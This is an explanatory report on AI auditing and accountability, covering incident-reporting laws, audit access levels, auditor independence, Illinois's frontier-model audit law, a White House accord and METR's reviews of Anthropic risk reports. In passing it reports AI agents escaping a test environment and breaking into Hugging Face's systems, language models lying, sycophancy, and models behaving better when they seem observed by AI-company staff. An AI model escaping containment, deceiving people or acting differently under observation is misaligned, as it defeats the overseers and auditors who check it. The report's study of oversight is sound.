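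The deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so they are less strict than they look. In the benefits case, the developer might learn of the nine-week suspensions only when the advice centre complained, and could then file on time about a harm that was already a year old. The EU's duty will also have little to apply to before December 2027, because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

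None of these laws makes the individual reports public. In the EU, the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine them. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year, starting in 2027. Until such figures appear, outsiders have no official count to compare with the press-based databases and cannot tell whether companies are reporting what they should.

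### How much surfaces, through whom and how late

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of AI incidents. Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about material risks, so the researchers also checked whether these companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI later caused. For 1,901 incidents, they had the company's filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, none of those filings mentioned that kind of risk.

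Companies' filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent, but its parent company's filings listed no matching risk before or afterwards. Language models did most of the classifying, though they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample. Even if a warning about any AI harm counts as a match, 26 per cent of the incidents have no match.

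Journalists appear to bring most harms to light, but the evidence for this is partly circular because it relies on databases compiled from news stories. Such databases can't show how many faults caseworkers reported to their managers or how many companies fixed quietly. They therefore provide only a minimum count of harms, and nobody knows what share of the total surfaces.

How long harms take to be found is nearly as hard to measure. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the date a database gave for the case because the records did not say when the harm began. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that a report can take days to months to enter a database. Twitter's cropping model had been running for more than two years before users exposed it, even though millions of people could see its output every day.

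Several auditors in Ojewale and colleagues' study proposed making companies disclose the AI systems they run, including each system's version, intended uses, expected users and past audit results. A register of these disclosures would not find a harm by itself. But in the first month of complaints, when most of the suspended claimants were still waiting for their money, it would have given the advice centre the information that it otherwise needed a records request to get.

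## Carrying out an audit

The city's audit office can't test the advice centre's complaint as it stands, so it first turns the complaint into a claim that evidence could disprove. It then decides what counts as part of the system, gets access, collects data, runs tests, works out how certain the results are and writes a report. In practice the order is looser, because a developer that refuses access can force the auditors to go back and choose a narrower claim.

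### The claim and the boundary

An audit needs a claim that a specific result would refute. "The benefits fraud model is fair" is too vague for this. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives a better example, the claim that an image classifier keeps a required accuracy after the tester adds a specified amount of noise to the pictures. A comparable claim for the fraud model would be that it wrongly flags hourly workers at most one percentage point more often than other claimants.

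The claim an audit tests can come from a law, a technical standard, the developer's advertising or the city's own promises. A regulator will care most about the law, but laws against discrimination often set no numerical limit on the gap between groups. A standard makes audits of different products comparable if its wording is precise. The city's promise to lift suspensions after two weeks is easy to check and hard for the city to dispute, although an organisation that promises little will easily pass an audit against its own promises. Auditors should decide exactly which claim to test before they see any results. If they compare twenty pairs of groups using the usual 5 per cent threshold, they should expect about one statistically significant gap by chance, even if the model treats everyone alike.

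Next comes the boundary. Diakopoulos distinguishes audits of a model, of its application and of the way an organisation governs it. For the benefits office, the choice would look like this:

| Scope | Question | Main evidence | What the audit would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does it flag honest hourly workers more often? | Scores for real or invented claims | The nine-week suspensions |
| Application | What happens to a claimant after a flag? | Logs, letters, investigators' decisions | Why the office launched with too few investigators |
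| Organisation | Who approved the launch, and what did they know? | Contracts, minutes, interviews | How often the model is wrong |

An audit of the model is the cheapest to repeat, and every other city that bought the product can use the results. An audit of the application examines the harm most directly, but its findings may not hold in a city with more investigators. An audit of the organisation can explain how the problem arose and may expose the same weakness in its other systems, but it depends heavily on documents and memories, and the people who made the decision may have left. For this complaint, the office should audit the application and include a test of the model. Diakopoulos points out that a deployer may rely on a model from another company, in which case the auditors need access to both.

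### What each kind of access can show

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into four kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | That the system fails on certain inputs, and how often in a sample | That no other failures exist, or what causes them |
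| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Signs of trouble that the final answer hides | Anything that depends on the parts still closed |
| White-box | Sees all the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and calculations, and can retrain it | Weaknesses that ordinary questions rarely trigger, hidden abilities, where a fault sits | What the developer intended, or how a customer uses the model |
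| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, design records, internal test results, details of use | Where a fault came from and what the developer knew | How the finished model behaves |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, while an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. The paper considers black-box access the minimum for any meaningful audit, mainly because the same training data can produce many different models, depending on choices made during training. Gaps in the data may suggest a bias, but an auditor has to test the trained model to find out whether the bias is there. Black-box tests also keep most trade secrets private, and an auditor can reuse them on a competitor's product.

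Such tests cannot reveal the reasons behind a design. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which in about 2017 made emoji reactions count five times as much as "likes" when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked about the weighting at the start.

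Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. To show what white-box access adds, they use the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only look for pandering by comparing answers to conservative and liberal users, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal state encodes the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot won't pander to them.

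Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's own servers without copying the weights, or having them work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can also require auditors to keep information confidential. Casper and colleagues also note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

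The meanings of these labels vary between papers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having a deployer's logs, prompts and records of a system's actions without the underlying model. The city's auditors need this kind of material to count false flags and measure delays, but Casper and colleagues' scheme would class most of it as outside-the-box. A request for access should therefore list the items wanted, such as "all flags and payment dates for the past year", rather than use a colour label.

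### What more access is worth

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how much auditors gain from deeper access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how much data the network had, and the network's size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. With a reasonably large auditor, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be estimated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

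The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's output for a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction improved the auditor's result by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and seeing the internal layers added about 0.11 more. This weakens one of Cen and Alur's arguments for black-box audits, that queries are guaranteed to reveal how a system behaves in practice, because they do so only if the developer returns the model's actual output for each query.

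In the third task, the auditor had to detect lies told by four large language models. It scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped auditors on types of lie they hadn't been trained on, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data often made the scores worse.

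The first two tasks used tiny models and synthetic data, so the exact figures won't apply to commercial systems, but the broad pattern still helps in deciding what to ask for. The city's auditors are looking for a gap in error rates, so they would gain more from another year of claims data than from the model's weights. If they suspected the developer of doctoring the answers, they would need to see inside the model or run their own copy.

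Access agreements can limit the questions auditors investigate as well as the evidence they see. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

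People who sue over discrimination may get even less access. In some US employment cases, they have to prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory method that worked as well. Read literally, this requires them to train a rival model, while the company withholds its data and model as trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them to estimate how fair a large model could be at the same level of performance. The defendant would still have to supply a small sample of training data and estimates of the size of its model and dataset. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data, so a court would have good reason to ask for more evidence.

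### Collecting data and running the tests

Auditors can use records of real decisions or invent test cases. Records show what happened to actual people, but only in situations that have already arisen. With invented cases, auditors can submit the same claim twice, varying only whether the claimant is paid hourly or monthly, and see whether the score changes. This isolates a cause but doesn't show how many people lost payments, so the audit office should use both methods. On online platforms, auditors can also collect data that users donate or create simulated users. Diakopoulos prefers donated data because it records real people's experience.

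Auditors also need a way to tell which decisions were wrong. In the city's case, an investigator checked every flagged claim, so the auditors can count false flags. Nobody checked the other 38,000 claims, so the auditors can't say how much fraud the model missed. An honest report would give the number of false flags and explain why it has no figure for missed fraud.

The testing software can itself go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which are standard question sets for measuring qualities such as truthfulness or bias. They ran the benchmarks on two small open models, altering the questions to see whether the scores changed only when they should. They found several faults that a reader of the final figures could not have spotted:

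- On two benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the model, so a stable score there meant nothing.
- In one test, the software could read only 44 per cent of a model's answers and marked the rest as wrong.
- A score of 0.99 on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness. In fact the software had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the model was choosing it almost every time.
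- One model's answers did not change when the researchers swapped demographic groups, which could mean that it was perfectly fair. But it got only 34 per cent of three-choice questions right, so it may have been guessing.

While repairing one fault, Li and colleagues introduced another, which made a toxicity test fall back on the most common answer. None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six of their checks, but none could have, because two of the checks were still only proposals. One team's audit of two models can show that such faults happen, but not how often. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every error, including how they found it, what the wrong figure looked like and how much the correction changed it. Auditors should do this, since it takes little work and readers otherwise can't tell a careful audit from a lucky one.

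### When the numbers cannot settle the question

Even faultless software can't make up for a small sample. Suppose an auditor examines 280 people whom a system should have accepted. It wrongly rejected 20 of the 200 in group A and 12 of the 80 in group B, or 10 per cent against 15 per cent. Group B's error rate is half as high again, which sounds serious. To find out how much of the five-point difference could be chance, the auditor first calculates its standard error:

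$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{80}} \approx 0.045$$

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference:

$$0.05 \pm 1.96 \times 0.045 \approx -0.04 \text{ to } +0.14$$

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in group B's favour to 14 points against it. This formula is an approximation, but a method better suited to small samples gives a similar range, from about 3 points in group B's favour to 15 against it. With either method, the audit cannot settle whether the system treats the groups differently. The auditors could truthfully report that they found no statistically significant difference, but this would not show that the system is fair.

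More data would help if it came from group B, whose 80 people account for most of the uncertainty. Even with a million people in group A, the interval would run from about −3 to +13 points. If the true rates are 10 and 15 per cent, the auditor needs about 680 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The city's auditors can estimate gaps much more precisely because they have records on all 40,000 claimants. The six-point gap they found between hourly workers and everyone else has an interval of about 5.4 to 6.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

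The right response to an inconclusive result depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a system is fair, the system passes, because the auditor who studied the 280 people has not shown otherwise. If the law requires the developer to show that the gap is below five points, the system is blocked, because the interval reaches 14 points. Lawmakers, or the auditor if they have not done so, should choose the rule before the test, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

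### Reports that reassure too much

Diakopoulos wants auditors to state which questions they asked, which thresholds they used and where their data fell short. Casper and colleagues would also have them state their methods and level of access. These details keep readers from mistaking an audit of 280 people for one of 40,000, and make it harder for the audited company to dismiss unfavorable findings by attacking the method.

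Leaving them out makes audit washing easier. The German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute, warns in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a poor audit is meaningless at best and at worst excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce. For example, if the city hired an auditor to compare only men and women, it could truthfully tell hourly workers that its model had passed an independent audit.

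The DNA-software study suggests that how much detailed standards help depends largely on their wording. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's and calculates how strongly the evidence links them. US laboratories must test the software themselves before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets out how. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues analysed five laboratory reports, totalling more than 280 pages, on a program called STRmix. They listed every "shall" requirement in the standard, read each as permissively as they could, and concluded that all five reports could count as compliant. They then compared the reports with what the standard's writers seemed to want.

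The reports fell short at every stage the researchers examined, from scope to documentation. An analyst has to tell the software how many people's DNA is in a sample, and mistakes can distort the result. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Yet two other laboratories gave the software the true number, which no analyst in a real case would have. Maryland's report described error rates of up to 16 per cent for missed matches as expected, but the laboratory had not stated beforehand what rate would be acceptable. To test whether repeated runs gave consistent results, Maryland used one sample and New York used eight, and neither explained why that was enough. Most importantly, no laboratory used the failures it observed to rule out any type of sample, although the main purpose of the exercise was to set such limits.

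The researchers trace these gaps to the standard's vague verbs. Under the standard, laboratories are to "consider" the effect of a wrong guess about the number of people and to "address" accuracy, and they can do both without measuring very much. The researchers recommend stating the minimum work required, who must do it and which steps come first. If a standard for benefit systems only required a city to "consider" delays, the city would write a sentence about them. If the standard required the average length of a suspension to be published, the city would have to disclose the nine-week figure.

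The study is better evidence of what the standard allows than of what it caused. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland claims that its report follows it. The researchers expected about a hundred such reports to exist but found only these five in the public repository. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence, which gives them expertise but perhaps also a point of view. Still, the passages they quote are public, and a weak standard has real consequences, since one federal court counted compliance with this one as a reason to admit the software's results.

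### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Some of the DNA audits also raise doubts about who did the work. A memo at the front of Colorado's report states that the software's developer submitted the summary and data files, and the developer held the copyright. The standard did not forbid this. A developer has an obvious interest in a good result. An outside auditor who hopes the same client will hire them again also has an interest, though a less obvious one. Confidentiality agreements make the conflict worse because, as *Outsider Oversight* points out, they can leave the audited company free to choose which findings to share.

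The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The system already had safeguards that people often propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost closer to 40,000, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

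The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, where previously the plants had picked their own. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

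Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit, often by a suspiciously small margin. The new system reduced such false readings by 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues found that even audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The dishonesty therefore came largely from the old system and not from a few bad firms. Plants in the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

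AI companies that choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest, so it is reasonable to expect some of the same dishonesty and some benefit from the same solution. A regulator that requires audits could collect a fee from each company, assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Several differences limit what the trial can prove about AI, however, and the paper reporting it cautions that the results may not apply to other sectors.

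Gujarat's auditors and the engineers who checked them measured the same pollutants with the same procedures. A second team can repeat a test of the fraud model in much the same way if the city has kept that version of the model and the data. An audit of the organisation is harder to repeat, because two honest auditors may read the same minutes and disagree about whether the managers were careless. In that case, paying auditors to agree with the second team would reward caution and imitation as much as accuracy.

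Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and few outsiders have the skills to audit them, so assigning auditors at random would offer less protection there. Hiring and lending software is a closer match to Gujarat, because many companies use similar products and an auditor can express part of the result as a number.

The regulator's power is probably the most important difference. Gujarat's pollution board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it often penalised plants when it had evidence against them. More truthful audits gave it better evidence, so the plants had a reason to clean up. A city that faces no penalty might have no such reason. A legislature also can't safely copy only the cheapest part of the reform, such as central payment. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment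 can't separate the effect of each. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without the repeat visits, for instance, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor.

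## Independent audits of frontier models

Until 2026, no American state required safety audits of the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. That year, Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits, California passed two laws on who may audit AI, and Virginia ordered a study of licences for auditors. In September, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors.

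### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act largely follows the laws of California and New York, which require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The main addition, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that a large developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year.

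The duty applies to few companies. A developer must have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's briefing on the bill. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers need no safety framework or audit until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first audit results may therefore not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

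Auditors will judge each developer largely by its own promises. A developer must write and publish a safety framework, and LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, lists subjects the framework must address, such as catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its own models. The law firm Akerman says the auditors then determine whether the developer follows its stated protocols, and it sees no clear way to verify this under the California and New York laws.

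Suppose one company promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to delay the release of any model that scores above a fixed limit. Another promises to "consider appropriate testing". The second company could pass its audit with hardly any tests, just as the DNA laboratories could comply with a standard full of vague verbs. Illinois can require a company to write about biological weapons, but an auditor can find a breach only if the company has promised something definite.

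SB 315 also has rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing audit results. Access matters most to the auditors, who under voluntary arrangements see only what the company chooses to show them. If a weakness in a model causes an accident in 2030, investigators could check the retained results to see whether anyone had noticed the weakness in 2028.

The Act also provides sources of evidence besides the yearly audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that employees get confidential channels for raising concerns. Large developers must also disclose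 how much third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Without that disclosure, a company could name an outside expert without revealing how much work the expert did.

The attorney general and the emergency agency enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* mentions a separate penalty for repeat violations. A $5 million fine would be less than 1 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit.

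The bill contains no private right of action, so people injured by a model cannot sue under it. A published audit could still help someone who already has a lawyer and a claim under another law, for instance by showing that the company knew about a fault, but the audit would not itself provide a remedy.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains how California's two laws on AI auditors fit together. It comes from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers in Illinois and California. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that check a developer's safety practices and legal compliance. AB 1405 creates a public-sector registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering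 or conducting AI audits.

If the state lets auditors register before the working groups finish, registration will be weak evidence of competence. The definition of an audit also matters, because a broad one could cover the academics and journalists who test systems without the company's permission and who have found many of the harms that companies missed.

Virginia is further behind. Its HB 797 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licences for third-party auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Until they pass one, developers and auditors in Virginia have no new duties.

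Congress has not set a national rule on independent audits of frontier models. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI and has "independent evaluation" in its full title, but it has not become law.

### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

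Under the Accord, each company sets up internal controls and a team to deal with risks, and brings in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board then reviews the results. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as describing "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight.

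The last layer is still inside the company. A board can be a forum in Bovens's sense because it can question and dismiss executives, but it also has a duty to look after the company's business. Trump called AI developers' safety commitments "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

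The original Accord had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the dates that the companies accepted in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have its board committee meet by the end of January. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the committee could meet on time without any findings from the auditor.

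Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also does not define who may act as auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might even help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and rules that favour accredited assessors would probably bring it business. Her objection is still fair, because a company could say it had hired an auditor after almost any kind of review.

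Outsiders also lack access to the government's own framework for vetting frontier models. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to share it only with selected companies.

| Stage | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | Safety framework; transparency report before release | Internal controls |
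| Harm discovery | Incident reports to the state; channels for employees | Internal monitoring team |
| Audit | Every year, by an independent third party | Outside auditor, with no date for finishing |
| Publication | Rules on publishing audit results | Reports go to a board committee |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and emergency agency | None |
| Remedy | None | None |

The Accord's advantage is speed. Under it, companies should have auditors under contract a full year before Illinois requires an audit, and they may find out early which kinds of access cause problems.

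### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, already does this kind of work and publishes its terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report and other materials. In February and March, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from redactions it points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

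Two more revealing engagements in the autumn concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, which argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, thinks severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and expects safeguards to limit much of the harm if it is wrong. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this does not replace an outside review.

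Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great damage. They put less weight on the safeguards and the training meant to align the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because each new model is more capable than the last, a judgement of low risk based on limited capability will soon be out of date.

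METR's reviewers had the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Some of these examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of knowing it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But it begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR also explained that much of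 this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. That makes the redactions more serious, because other researchers might have interpreted the evidence differently.

METR's formal terms were worse in October than in November. In October, Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and METR had only the internal report to work from, yet the review was published without redactions. In November, METR saw extensive internal data and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but the redactions removed most of the best evidence from the public version. This is probably because a reviewer with more access relies on more confidential information. Lawmakers who require deep access should therefore expect public reports to be less well supported, unless they also provide someone to check the redacted material.

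Financial audits have a similar problem, because investors read an auditor's opinion but never see the working papers behind it. In the United States, however, accounting rules define what the opinion means, and a public oversight board can inspect the papers. No equivalent body can inspect the evidence on behalf of METR's readers. A regulator or a second auditor could examine the redacted evidence in confidence, which would reassure the public without helping Anthropic's competitors.

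METR's findings may have influenced Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, so the timing alone does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

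### Auditors inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports objections to the proposal. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

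Both also distrust Anthropic's right to redact. Amodei ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and would limit redactions to security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Edwards expects political and commercial motives to determine what is redacted anyway. "Proprietary" is a broad category at an AI company, because almost everything an auditor might find interesting would also interest a competitor.

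Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies supports the point about independence. Amodei had compared his plan to regulators placing supervisors inside banks, but banks cannot ask those supervisors to leave.

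The October review weakens the charge of excessive friendliness, because METR publicly called Anthropic's argument inadequate under terms that let Anthropic suppress the whole document. The review does not answer the point about authority. Anthropic allowed its publication, and outsiders cannot know what Anthropic would have done with a finding that threatened a launch.

The models may also respond differently to insiders. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. An auditor using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour in settings that give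 no sign of observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not help anticipate new problems. Auditors could use samples to check known faults and designed tests to look for new ones.

### Whether frontier auditing is a profession yet

Supporters of mandatory audits often use accounting as an example. The Transparency Coalition points out that big accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving those of Enron, the energy company brought down by fraud. The case is also evidence against relying on reputation, because Andersen had an excellent one when it approved the accounts, and it collapsed too late to protect Enron's investors.

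Concern for reputation also does less to keep auditors honest in a small market. An accounting firm with a thousand clients has good reason to lose one rather than approve false accounts. An audit firm that specialises in frontier models might have only three clients, so losing one would cost it a third of its business.

Bramwell (2026), in *Column*, objects that the Illinois statute requires an audit and describes "a profession that does not exist". This is mostly true as of 2026. Krywko found no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier model, and qualified people are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, or nobody can audit that role's work.

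It is a weaker argument against the law, because developers have until 2028 and few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. The older assurance industry is already entering the market. Desai describes a joint product from the accountants' institute AICPA and a company called AIUC, which combines an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Knowing how to examine controls is useful, but it does not qualify anyone to judge whether a model is hiding an ability.

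The greater danger is that firms will meet the demand with cheap, undemanding audits. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another working auditor, makes this case and argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Like Desai, he has a commercial interest, but Gujarat's experience with underpaid auditors supports his argument.

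The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last could easily happen. A company sued over an accident might show the court a clean audit as evidence of reasonable care, even if the auditor never examined the part that failed. A law could prevent this by stating that an audit is no defence for anything outside its scope.

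The worry about neglected harms already has some basis. The Illinois frameworks centre on catastrophic risk, and the Accord centres on whether companies keep control of their models. An auditor could do everything either one requires without considering a housing claimant who waited nine weeks for her money. Other laws may protect her better, but policymakers may be slower to write them if they believe they have dealt with AI audits.

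### Levels of assurance

The word "audit" can mean a week spent reviewing a document or a year spent inside a company, so readers need a way to tell these apart. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

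METR's October review would probably fall at or below the bottom of this scale, since the reviewers worked only from a report written by Anthropic. The November assessment would rank higher because METR had more access, but METR still relied on data from Anthropic, and the assessment would fall far short of AAL-4.

Assurance levels would make vague promises easier to compare. A company that told the White House it had hired an auditor could add that the audit would reach AAL-2, and a legislature could raise the required level as auditors gained experience. The scale could also mislead customers, who may take a high level to mean a safe model. It measures how much confidence an audit justifies, so a dangerous model could fail an AAL-4 audit while a harmless one passed at AAL-1. A published level should therefore always come with the audit's finding.

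### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the response showed how much of an accountability pipeline existed for frontier models before the new audit duties applied.

According to the New York Times, as summarised by Duball, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack, and executives pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. This is a common problem when assessors have no power to stop the work they assess.

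After the incident, a brief outside investigation at OpenAI's offices served as a kind of audit and gave the public some independent information. The incident also set off the political pressure that led to one of its main consequences, the voluntary promises in the Accord.

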